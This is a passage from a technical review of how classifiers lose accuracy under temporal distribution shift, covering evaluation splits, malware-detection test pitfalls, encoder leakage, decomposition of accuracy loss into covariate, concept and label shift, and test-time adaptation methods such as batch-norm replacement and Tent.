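None of these scores include the cells to the left of the diagonal. Those cells are still worth checking, because low values would mean that a model had become worse at older data as newer data came in.

The matrix also gives the results of the other two protocols. Eval-Fix with a cut after period 1 uses the first row and gives an average of 80 and a worst value of 76. Eval-Stream with K = 1 uses the cells just right of the diagonal and gives (84 + 86)/2 = 85. So a company that retrains after every period should expect about 85%, and one that retrained after period 1 and then waited two periods would have averaged 80%. The future score of 82 matches neither company's result. Holzinger and Colletti advise considering the expected time between retrainings when choosing a model.

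Decay also depends on the number of periods in the matrix. With three periods, two of the three future cells test the model one period ahead. With ten periods, only nine of the 45 do, and the rest test it further ahead, so the same model on the same kind of data would usually show more decay. Plotting accuracy against the gap between training and test period, which Holzinger and Colletti also do, is a better way to compare datasets of different lengths.

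They leave a cell empty when a period has too few examples, and average over the remaining cells. Two models' averages are then comparable only if they cover the same cells. Each row requires one training run per random seed, and they used five seeds for the portraits and three for the text datasets.

### The dispute over validation data

Developers also need validation data to choose between models and settings, and often to decide when to stop training. Researchers disagree about which period this data should come from.

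For their own benchmark of eight industrial datasets, covering outcomes such as loan defaults and delivery times, Rubachev and colleagues train on the oldest data, validate on newer data and test on the newest. Validation then resembles the real task, because in both cases the model has to predict outcomes later than its training data.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same benchmark and kept its test sets, but drew the validation examples at random from all the data before the test period. Performance improved by 2.17%, averaged over 11 methods. The models also became less stable, with the standard deviation of their scores rising by 154% on average.

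They attribute the improvement to two weaknesses of the time-ordered split. First, the split reserves the newest data for validation, so the training data end well before the test period begins. When they removed this lag for three of the methods and kept the validation and test sets the same, performance rose by 1.62%. Second, the validation data are closer in time to the training data than the test data are, so developers choose settings that suit a shorter gap than the one between training and test data. Reducing this mismatch raised performance by 0.59%.

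Cai and Ye then reversed the usual order, validating on the oldest data and training on newer data up to the start of the test period. This gave nearly the same improvement as the random split, 2.18%, while the standard deviation rose by only 17%.

Their method assumes that a jump backwards in time is about as hard as an equally long jump forwards. In support, they show that the distance between data from two dates depends largely on how far apart the dates are. But their distance measure is symmetric, so it could not have revealed a difference between the two directions. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found such a difference in the web text that developers use to train language models: training on the past and testing on the future hurts performance more than the reverse. Validation on old data may therefore select good settings but overestimate future accuracy. A random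 validation set has the same drawback, since it measures in-distribution accuracy.

Yao and colleagues avoid the lag in another way. They choose their settings by cross-validation within the training years and then train the final model on the whole training set. With time-ordered validation, one could similarly choose settings on the last year before the cut and then retrain with that year included. This is awkward for models that use validation data to determine when training stops, as most deep models for tabular data do. Holzinger and Colletti avoid the problem by training for a fixed number of passes through the data.

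The dispute is only about data from before the test period. In all of these schemes, including the random one, the final test set comes after every training and validation example. Rubachev and colleagues compared time-ordered test sets with random ones of the same size and found that the random ones can overstate performance and change which method looks best. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a larger lead over neural networks on the random test sets. The researchers suspect that it benefited from information about the test period that leaked into the training data through the random split.

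### Future samples and false proportions

Malware research offers the best-documented examples of tests that went wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

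F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores depended heavily on how they divided the apps:

| Division of the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

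Malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training data, which makes the others easy to recognise. In real use, new families keep appearing that were not in the training data.

A subtler mistake is to draw the classes from different periods, which happens easily when researchers take malicious and harmless apps from different sources. If the harmless apps are newer, they may call Android functions that did not exist when the malicious ones were written. A classifier can then score well by detecting an app's age, without learning what makes an app malicious.

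The share of malware in the test set matters just as much. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so its precision is 67% and its F1 is 0.77. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector raises 810 correct alarms and five false ones, and its F1 rises to 0.94. The effect was much larger for a real detector, MaMaDroid, which was trained on 2014 data with 90% malware. Its F1 on later apps was 0.96 when 90% of them were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were.

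The rules that follow from this apply well beyond malware:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each period, the examples of all classes must come from the same stretch of time.
- The classes in the test set must have the proportions that the classifier will meet in use. Developers may change the proportions in the training set if that helps.

The last rule is the hardest to follow, because the true proportions are often uncertain. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. Pendlebury and colleagues used 10% and let it vary between 8% and 12% from month to month. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) kept that figure in an extended version of the study with 259,230 apps up to 2018, but warned against treating it as a universal benchmark. Holding the proportion nearly constant also removes most of the label shift from the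 test, so it is better to keep the real proportions where they are known for each period.

Both versions of the study also leave out apps that only a few antivirus programs flag, which make up about 13% of the source collection in the first version and 9% in the second. This gives cleaner labels, but a deployed detector has to classify those apps too, and they are probably among the hardest.

### Leakage through a pretrained encoder

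A split that follows all of these rules can still expose the model to data from the test period. Many classifiers now use a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers and was already trained on a large body of other data. The developer trains a small classifier on those numbers. The split applies only to the small classifier's data, so the encoder may have learned from text or images from the test period.

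This has happened in the benchmarks. Holzinger and Colletti used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, for every row of their matrix of research papers, which begins in 2000. The row with a 2010 cutoff therefore does not show how well a classifier built in 2010 would have performed. They observe that the encoder had already learned the later vocabulary, so temporal shift could do little to lower its performance. Yao and colleagues tested DistilBERT, also from 2019, on headlines from 2016 to 2018.

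*SkinAdvisor* (2026) describes the same fault in a working system that forecasts sales of skins, which are decorative video game items. Its encoder had learned from player preference data that included data from after the test items launched. Because the encoder was not trained on sales figures, the data split looked clean and the standard checks did not detect the fault. The developers fixed it by saving a version of the encoder for each season of the game and using only versions that existed on the forecast date.

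Few people can do this with a large public encoder, so it helps to measure the leakage. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) proposes keeping the old text fixed and changing only the encoder's training-data cutoff. In one test, the task is to predict the year of a person's death from a biography written while the person was alive. If encoders with later cutoffs do better on the same biographies, they have probably learned the answers from their training data. The design includes a control in which the text states the year of death. Without this control, finding no difference could just mean that the test was too weak to detect leakage.

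One could test a classifier in a similar way by swapping in an encoder with an earlier cutoff and measuring how far future accuracy falls. The encoders should have the same design and differ only in the dates of their training data, since newer encoders are often better for other reasons. If no such series exists, the safest choice is to place the cut after the encoder's training data ends. This rules out much of the existing material. The school portraits, the satellite images, the product photographs and Yao and colleagues' paper titles all end by 2022, so the training data of an encoder trained on web data from 2023 or later may include any of them.

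### Later periods that are harder

A drop in accuracy after the cut does not prove the model is out of date. The later examples may be harder for any model, for instance because they are noisier or the classes look more alike.

Yao and colleagues checked whether the later examples were simply harder by training a second model on data from all periods and testing it on those same examples. If they were harder, the second model should also do badly. On paper titles, the first model's accuracy fell from 53.8% in-distribution to 45.9% on later titles, while the second model reached 52.1% on the later titles. Training on recent data thus recovered 6.2 of the 7.9 lost points, so difficulty explains at most a small part of the drop.

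They conclude that difficulty does not explain the drop in any of their tasks, but one of their results contradicts this. For predicting whether a patient would soon return to hospital, adding the later data lowered accuracy on the later period from 61.3% to 57.2%. They also do not state whether they removed the test examples from the enlarged training set. If they did not, the second model was trained on many of the test answers. A cleaner control would split each later period in two, train on one half and test on the other. It would also keep the total number of training examples the same, so that the second model does not benefit from more data.

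Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, build the same comparison into the score. They divide the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained in the test period itself. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy in period τ of a model trained at time t, the temporal transfer ratio is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

with values above 1 cut to 1. In the invented matrix, the model from period 1 has a ratio of 84/93 = 0.90 in period 2 and 76/94 = 0.81 in period 3. Suppose now that period 3 were so hard that even a newly trained model reached only 80%. The old model's 76% would then give a ratio of 0.95, and retraining could gain only four points.

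They derive two of their three measures from this ratio. The temporal adaptation score divides the old model's mean accuracy over the next n periods by the mean accuracy of the newly trained models in those periods. For the model from period 1, this gives 80/93.5 = 0.86. The stability horizon is the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t + h) is at least a chosen tolerance δ. With δ = 0.9, the model from period 1 has a stability horizon of one period. But a model with ratios of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.92 gets a horizon of three, even though it fell below the tolerance in the second period. For planning a replacement, it is more useful to know when the model first falls below the tolerance.

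Their remaining measure, the drift horizon, adds up the changes in accuracy since training and records when the sum becomes large. Let c_h be the size of the change after h periods, up or down, compared with the model's accuracy in its own training period. The running sum S starts at zero, and each period adds c_h minus an allowance ε for random fluctuation:

S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + c_h − ε)

The drift horizon is the first h at which S_h exceeds a threshold λ. With ε = 2 and λ = 10 points, the model from period 1 has S_1 = 8 − 2 = 6 and S_2 = 6 + 16 − 2 = 20, so its drift horizon is two periods. This measure does not correct for difficulty, because it compares the model only with its own earlier accuracy. It also counts an improvement as drift.

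The choice of thresholds and the length of the data can largely determine such numbers. On the satellite images, Iovine and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which tolerates the loss of 40% of the achievable accuracy. They report drift horizons of about six years for most methods and interpret this as a common limit. But they could look only six years ahead, and they recorded a 7 whenever the sum stayed below the threshold. For one method whose yearly values they list, eight out of ten were 7s, so its average of 6.4 mostly means that they detected no drift.

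The adaptation score is more informative. For the school portraits around 1970, one method had an in-distribution accuracy of about 99% and a future accuracy of about 77%, but an adaptation score of nearly 90%. Newly trained models must therefore have averaged about 86% in the following years. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from harder data and nine from the age of the model. Yao and colleagues' control partly supports this. When the training data included all periods, accuracy on the later portraits averaged 94.6% but was only 78.6% in the worst year, so some years do seem to be hard, even if the later portraits as a whole are not.

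These comparisons use the newly trained model to measure how difficult the data is. If that model had too few recent training examples, its low accuracy would make the data seem harder than it is, and the old model's score would be too high. Both methods also need labels from the later periods, which a developer has when testing on historical data but usually lacks for a classifier already in use.

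## Measuring the loss of accuracy and finding its cause

The usual baseline for measuring the effect of time is an ordinarily trained model, one that developers fit to the training data without any special method for temporal shift. Yao and colleagues tested such models on six tasks in 2022, with a single cut for each. The scores are in per cent:

| Task | Measure | In-distribution | Future | Loss in points |
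|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | Accuracy | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.49 |
| Satellite images | Accuracy | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 |
| Return to hospital | Accuracy | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.67 |
| Death in hospital | AUC | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.00 |
| News headlines | Accuracy | 79.40 | 70.42 | 8.98 |
| Paper titles | Accuracy | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

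The mean loss is about 11.5 points. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% in their abstract, but that figure does not follow from this table. Even dividing each loss by the in-distribution score gives an average of only 14.6%.

An average over such different tasks means little. The error rate rose from 2.0% to 20.5% on the portraits and from 41.9% to 45.9% on the satellite images, but the portraits' test period is several times longer.

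The results also vary with the random seed. Yao and colleagues trained each model three times with different seeds. For the portraits, the standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points in-distribution and 6.2 points on the future data. For predicting deaths in hospital, it rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points. Models that perform almost identically before the cut can therefore differ a lot afterwards, so a single training run gives little information about the loss to expect.

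Accuracy does not always fall steadily with time either. The portrait models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) suggests that this is because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's hairstyles around 1930, which were in the training data. This explanation comes from looking at the pictures, but results from Holzinger and Colletti fit it. Their largest convolutional network, trained on portraits up to 1978, correctly classified 85.9% of the held-out portraits from 1978 and 91.4% of all later ones, so the late 1970s were hard even for a model trained on portraits from those years.

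### A million Android apps

The largest losses come from malware detection, where the authors of malicious programs change them on purpose. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They described each app by 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera. They then trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for the in-distribution test. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had the best in-distribution F1. Its average scores, in per cent, were:

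| | In-distribution | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.49 | 59.48 | 47.24 |
| Malicious apps missed | 1.74 | 50.51 | 64.10 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.69 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| AUC | 99.55 | 74.05 | 78.04 |

The detector went from missing one malicious app in 57 to missing nearly two in three. Meanwhile, it raised fewer false alarms.

F1 varied widely between years around these averages. Its standard deviation, taken over years and training runs, is 28 points for 2016–2017 and 27 points for 2018–2025. F1 fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. The 47% average is therefore not a reliable forecast for any particular year.

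Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless apps a year because they wanted many kinds of malware in the data. Pendlebury and colleagues used a more realistic 10% malware. At that proportion, the same error rates would give an in-distribution F1 of about 88% instead of 97%. The F1 on later data would hardly change, at about 49%, so the loss would be about 40 points instead of 50.

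Not enough malware could be found for the last years of the dataset, which has 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, against 44,640 harmless ones from 2025. A detector that caught all 23 and flagged 1.3% of those harmless apps would raise about 580 false alarms, and its F1 would be 7%. A low F1 in 2025 is therefore nearly inevitable and is little evidence that the detector is out of date. The share of malicious apps missed and the share of harmless apps flagged are better measures, because they do not depend on how common malware is. Even so, the average across years gives 2025, with its 23 malicious apps, the same weight as 2020, with 46,355.

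### A worse ranking or a misplaced threshold

A detector gives each app a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. It can lose accuracy because it no longer ranks malicious apps above harmless ones, or because the threshold is in the wrong place while the ranking is still good. Suppose malicious apps used to score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.2, with a threshold of 0.5. If the scores fall to 0.45 and 0.1, the detector misses every malicious app, although it still ranks them all above the harmless ones.

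AUC depends only on how a detector ranks samples, not on its threshold. LightGBM's AUC did not fall steadily. It was 74% in 2016–2017 and 78% in 2018–2025, while the share of missed malware rose from 51% to 64%. Two of the other three detectors showed the same pattern. False alarms fell as missed malware rose, which also fits a general drop in the scores. So part of the loss probably comes from the threshold.

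The choice of threshold cannot explain most of the loss here, because the AUC had dropped by 25 points from its in-distribution value, and changing the threshold does not change how the classifier ranks examples. The rise from 74% to 78% is also small compared with the spread of more than 20 points between years and runs.

On API Graph, a set of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, Haque and colleagues found that LightGBM's AUC fell only from 98.9% to 95.7%, but the share of missed malware rose from 22% to 45%. Because the AUC stayed high, most of the missed apps must still have ranked above most harmless ones. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

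Reporting AUC alongside a measure that depends on the threshold is therefore useful. If only the threshold-dependent measure falls, moving the threshold or recalibrating the model may be enough, and either takes far fewer resources than training a new model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) defines recalibration as adjusting the model's outputs without changing their ranking.

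Haque and colleagues suggest instead that there were few false alarms because harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. Their data show how much the malicious apps changed, since only ten of the 1,380 malware families they found appear in every year up to 2024.

### Which kinds of model lose most

Holzinger and Colletti asked whether a model's design affects how fast it ages. On the school portraits they compared 12 networks trained from scratch with nine frozen encoders, pretrained networks to which they added only a small trained final layer. The following averages cover all training cutoffs, in per cent. The last column divides the loss by the model's lead over guessing, which would score 50%:

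| Model | In-distribution | Future | Loss in points | Loss as share of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, large | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32 |
| Convolutional network, medium | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 | 33 |
| Plain network, large | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35 |
| Plain network, small | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37 |
| Frozen encoder ConvNeXt-S | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31 |
| Frozen encoder DINOv3-S | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50 |

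A convolutional network detects small local patterns anywhere in the image, whereas a plain network takes the image as input in the form of a list of pixels. The most accurate convolutional networks lost about 14 points of accuracy, the small plain network lost 7.1, and the frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4.

Holzinger and Colletti explain this by the features each network learns. A convolutional network learns the local details that best separate the classes in the training years, and those details are the first to change. They support this with maps of the pixels that most influence each prediction. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, these pixels narrowed to two spots at the eyes for the convolutional network but stayed spread over the whole frame for the plain network. They add that the analysis is descriptive and does not isolate the cues responsible.

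They conclude that the model with the best in-distribution score is often the least robust in use. This is true when the loss is measured in percentage points, but it could mislead someone choosing a model, because the convolutional networks also had the highest future accuracy. The small plain network lost few points partly because it started with a small lead over guessing, and it lost a slightly larger share of that lead than the large convolutional network did. The accuracy curves converge and cross at the widest time gaps, but only the earliest cutoffs allow such gaps, and there are few early portraits. All 21 models trained on portraits from 1905 alone scored between 44% and 51% on later years.

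The ranking of designs by accuracy lost also changes with the training cutoff. For models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost the most, 21.4 points on average, compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks and 12.4 for the plain ones. The accuracy of CLIP, one of the frozen encoders, fell from 94.3% to 69.9%. For models trained up to 1978, nearly every design did better on later years than on 1978. The overall averages are therefore not enough to conclude that frozen encoders lose accuracy slowly.

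Holzinger and Colletti also acknowledge that they did not match the models for size. The small plain network has about 98,000 parameters. The medium and large plain networks, with 410,000 and 2.1 million parameters, lost 12.7 and 12.2 points, about as much as the smallest convolutional network. They have no more built-in spatial structure than the small plain network, so its small size and low accuracy probably explain its steadiness better than its design does.

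The designs hardly differed on research papers, where every model trained on the task used RoBERTa's frozen text features. The average AUC over seven subject categories was between 97.2% and 98.1% in-distribution and fell by 2.7 to 3.4 points. Only two other pretrained encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost clearly more, at 6.5 and 7.3 points. Holzinger and Colletti argue that the features already captured a paper's topic, so no design could gain an advantage and later lose it. AUC also doesn't reflect misplaced thresholds, so a deployed system that has to choose a category might have lost more.

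### Comparing the inputs

Once accuracy has fallen, the easiest check is to compare old and new inputs, because it requires no labels. One way is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to predict which period an input comes from. If it does no better than chance on held-out inputs, the check has detected no change in P(x). If it does well, the inputs it classifies most confidently as new are a good place to start looking for what changed.

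A change may come from a fault in the data. If a software update makes the supermarket scale's camera swap red and blue, the shop should fix the camera, not the classifier. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. They reproduce both kinds of change on old data with known labels, then measure the model's performance with and without the faults. In tests with simulated faults, treating the two sources separately generally gave better estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

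A large change in the inputs may also be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports on a tumour classifier used on tissue images from two new sites. The images from both sites differed greatly from the original ones, but performance fell substantially at only one site.

### Estimating the new class frequencies

The next candidate is label shift, a change in how often each class occurs. The new class frequencies can be estimated by counting the classifier's predictions and correcting for its mistakes, using held-out data that shows how often it confuses one class with another. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) turned this into a method that works with any classifier.

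Suppose that the fruit scale has to tell strawberries from raspberries. On held-out data, half of them strawberries, it made these predictions:

| | Actual strawberries | Actual raspberries |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted strawberry | 90% | 20% |
| Predicted raspberry | 10% | 80% |

This is a confusion matrix, and the accuracy is 85%. In August, the scale predicts "strawberry" for 41% of the fruit. If q is the true share of strawberries, then

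0.9 q + 0.2 (1 − q) = 0.41

so q = 0.21/0.7 = 0.30. Only 30% of the fruit are strawberries, not 41%. One can now also work out how much accuracy label shift should have cost. With 30% strawberries, the expected accuracy is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83%, a loss of two points. If a labelled sample from August shows 75%, the other eight points have a different cause.

With more classes, let C_{ji} be the share of class i that the classifier labels as j, μ_j the share of new inputs that it labels as j, and q_i the unknown share of class i. Then

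μ = C q, so q = C⁻¹ μ

The classifier need not be accurate, but the matrix C must have an inverse, so the classifier's predictions must differ enough between classes. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inverting C amplifies small errors. In the fruit example, an error of one point in the observed 41% changes q by 1/0.7 = 1.4 points. If the scale labeled 55% of strawberries and 45% of raspberries "strawberry", the same error would change q by ten points.

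For gradual change, the more serious limitation is the assumption that each class keeps its appearance. Suppose the shop still sells equal amounts of both fruits, but has switched to a paler strawberry that the scale recognises only half the time. The scale now predicts "strawberry" for 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35% of the fruit. The formula gives q = 0.15/0.7, or 21%, although the true share is still 50%. An estimate below 0 or above 100% would expose the mistake, but 21% looks reasonable. The method is safest over short periods or for classes that change little. For phones over a decade, the estimate would mix changes in frequency with changes in design.

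### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

A pure concept shift does not change the unlabelled data, so an accuracy estimate based on such data can be badly wrong. For example, a two-class classifier that is right on 90% of new images under the old labelling rule would be right on only 10% of the same images if every label were reversed. An estimate based on the images alone would be the same in both cases.

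Any method that estimates accuracy from the old labelled data and any number of new images returns the same estimate e in both worlds, because the data and images are the same in both. The errors are |e − 90| and |e − 10| points, which add up to at least 80, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 40 points in one of the two worlds.

Complete reversals are rare, but the argument also applies to small changes. When the shop switches to organic bananas, the scale's accuracy falls by bananas' share of sales. The images and predictions stay the same, so the class-frequency formula would show no change.

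*Explanation Shift* (2023) cites published theorems showing that a model's decline cannot be predicted from unlabelled data alone. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels must therefore assume something about how the data distribution changed, for example that P(y | x) or P(x | y) stayed fixed. Such an assumption may be reasonable for whole school portraits but is riskier for paper titles and product codes.

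### Labelling a small recent sample

Labels for ten random new images are enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the classifier would get about nine right in world A and one in world B. Detecting a smaller change requires more labels. With 400 random labeled examples and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 1.8 points, which is small enough to distinguish 85% from 90% but not from 87%.

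A random sample shows how much accuracy has fallen, but the drop alone does not establish concept shift, since the model may just be failing on unfamiliar inputs. New inputs that closely resemble old ones can help identify concept shift. If the model used to be right on such inputs and is now often wrong, their correct labels have probably changed.

The people who assign the labels may also have changed. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a model that outlines brain lesions and does worse at a new hospital. The scanner may be different, or the radiologists there may draw the outlines differently. A simple check is to mix some old examples into the new sample and have the same people label both. If their labels for the old examples differ from the original ones, the apparent concept shift comes at least partly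 from the labelling.

### Splitting the loss into parts

A labelled sample also makes it possible to say how many points each kind of shift has cost. Let a_old(x) be the model's accuracy on old examples with input x, and a_new(x) its accuracy on new ones. The simplest split, used by Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, is

loss = (E_old[a_old] − E_new[a_old]) + E_new[a_old − a_new]

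where E_old and E_new are averages over the old and the new inputs. The part in round brackets is the cost of covariate shift, because only the inputs change. The rest is the cost of concept shift, because the inputs stay the same and only the labels change.

Gradual structural change can leave this formula undefined. For example, if x is a phone that did not exist in the training period, a_old(x) has no value. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails wherever old and new inputs do not overlap, and proposes a replacement.

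Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare labels only where the two periods overlap. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new data, they define a shared distribution S with

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

It gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods and none to inputs that occur in only one. The loss then has three parts:

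loss = (E_old[a_old] − E_S[a_old]) + E_S[a_old − a_new] + (E_S[a_new] − E_new[a_new])

This invented example has three kinds of paper title. The first kind has a settled category. The second kind is about attacks on neural networks, a topic that used to belong mainly to security. The third kind contains words that did not exist during the training period.

| Kind of title | Old share | New share | Shared weight | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
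|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled topic | 60% | 30% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Attacks on networks | 40% | 40% | 50% | 85% | 75% |
| New words | 0% | 30% | 0% | none | 55% |

Overall accuracy falls from 91% to 75%. On the shared distribution, it is 90% with the old labels and 85% with the new ones. The 16 lost points therefore split as follows:

- 91 − 90 = 1 point, because harder titles of a known kind have become more common
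- 90 − 85 = 5 points, because similar titles now have different labels
- 85 − 75 = 10 points, because of titles that the model has never seen

In practice nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for images or titles, but the domain classifier's output is enough to compute the weights. With equal numbers of old and new examples, one weights each old example by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new example by the estimated probability that it is old. In the example, a title on a settled topic is new with probability 30/(60 + 30) = 1/3, so the old titles of this kind get a total weight of 60 × 1/3 = 20. Titles about attacks get 40 × 1/2 = 20, so the two kinds count equally, as in the table. One then computes the weighted accuracies. This requires only enough new labels for a test, far fewer than training a new model requires.

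Cai and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the cause. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method correctly attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Apparent concept shift can be a sign that the model lacks a relevant input.

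### What such splits have found

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this split to tables of census and traffic data, mostly comparing different places. In at least 80% of the 169 pairs of datasets between which accuracy fell by more than eight points, a change in the relationship between inputs and labels accounted for most of the loss. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version last revised in 2025, covers eight datasets and reaches the same conclusion.

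The exception was the only temporal shift among the seven that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. The task was to predict whether people have public health insurance, with training data from 2010 and test data from 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Only 13% of that drop, less than one point, came from a changed link between inputs and labels, and the rest came from changes in the inputs. This is a reason not to assume that shifts over time behave like shifts between places, though one case can't establish a rule. Liu and colleagues also expect concept shift to be less common in images and text than in tables, because a picture usually contains the information needed to label it, while a table often leaves some out.

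How much of a loss in accuracy is attributed to each kind of shift depends on whether one splits by input or by label. In the earlier invented example, 20 of the 30 titles containing "neural network attack" were labelled security at first, and 20 of 70 were later. A classifier that always answers "security" falls from 67% to 29% on these titles. Splitting by input attributes all 38 points to concept shift, since the same phrase now has a different most likely label. Splitting by label attributes them all to label shift, because the classifier gets every security title right and every machine-learning title wrong in both periods, and only the mix has changed. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful here because it means that updating the class frequencies would be enough to correct the predictions. Cai and colleagues' method allows either split, and *A unified framework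 for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in P(x), P(y), P(x | y) and P(y | x), so one can compare the results before choosing.

An average can also hide the group that is losing the most accuracy. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, a small difference that could conceal a large one for some patients. Their method first tests, separately for covariate and concept shift, whether any group above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy. If so, it looks for a few input variables that could explain the loss. In the product photographs, accuracy over time fell quickly for phones and barely at all for taxis, so a developer who knew only the average might collect new pictures of every category.

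With images, the main difficulty is finding enough overlap between periods. A domain classifier may identify the period from the film, scanner or satellite, leaving hardly any images that count as shared. The split would then attribute nearly all the loss of accuracy to new inputs, even if the content had barely changed. Cai and colleagues therefore used the network's learned features instead of the pixels. This restores some overlap, but the result then depends as much on what the network learned as on what changed in the world.

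They applied this version to the satellite images from *WILDS*. For an ordinarily trained network, most of the loss of accuracy came from changes in the features. They then examined a network trained with DANN, a domain adaptation method that uses unlabelled new images to learn features that look the same in both periods. DANN reduced the loss from changed features, but the loss from a changed link between features and labels grew, and accuracy on the new images was no better. DANN had given the new images features like those of old images, but too often those old images had a different label.

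## Adapting a deployed model to unlabelled data

A deployed model receives many new inputs but few correct labels for them. A supermarket scale, for example, photographs hundreds of pieces of fruit before anyone checks one of its suggestions. Test-time adaptation uses these unlabelled inputs to adjust the model while it is in use, without the original training data. The inputs usually arrive in batches. Some methods carry their adjustments from one batch to the next, while others reset to the source model (the model as released) for each batch.

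These methods use no labels, so none of them can detect a pure concept shift. On other shifts, their results differ mostly because they change different parts of the model.

### Replacing the normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. Such a layer treats each channel separately, a channel being the responses of one learned filter at every position in the image. It turns each response a into

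z = γ (a − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset learned in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. In use, the network relies on stored values from the training data, μ_s and σ_s. As *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) explains, this makes the prediction for an image depend on that image alone and not on the rest of the batch.

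The simplest adaptation method goes back to using the current batch. It computes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of each channel over the new images and uses them instead of the stored values. This requires no further training. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, write the effect as a change to the responses:

ã = (σ_s / σ_t) (a − μ_t) + μ_s

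Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and grease on the lens changes these to 14 and 2. A response of 16 is one standard deviation above the new mean. The formula turns it into (4/2)(16 − 14) + 10 = 14, which is one standard deviation above the old mean, so the later layers receive values like those in training.

The estimates are poor if the batch is small. One remedy is a weighted average of the old and new statistics. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) includes this variant in its comparison of 13 methods.

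### Making predictions more confident

Tent, short for test entropy minimisation, also replaces the statistics, and then adjusts γ and β to make the predictions more confident. For each image x_i, the network gives every class c a probability p(c | x_i). The mean entropy of a batch of B images is

L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p(c | x_i) log p(c | x_i)

L is zero if the network puts all its probability on one class for every image, and highest if it spreads the probability evenly across the classes. For each batch, Tent changes γ and β by a small step in the direction that lowers L.

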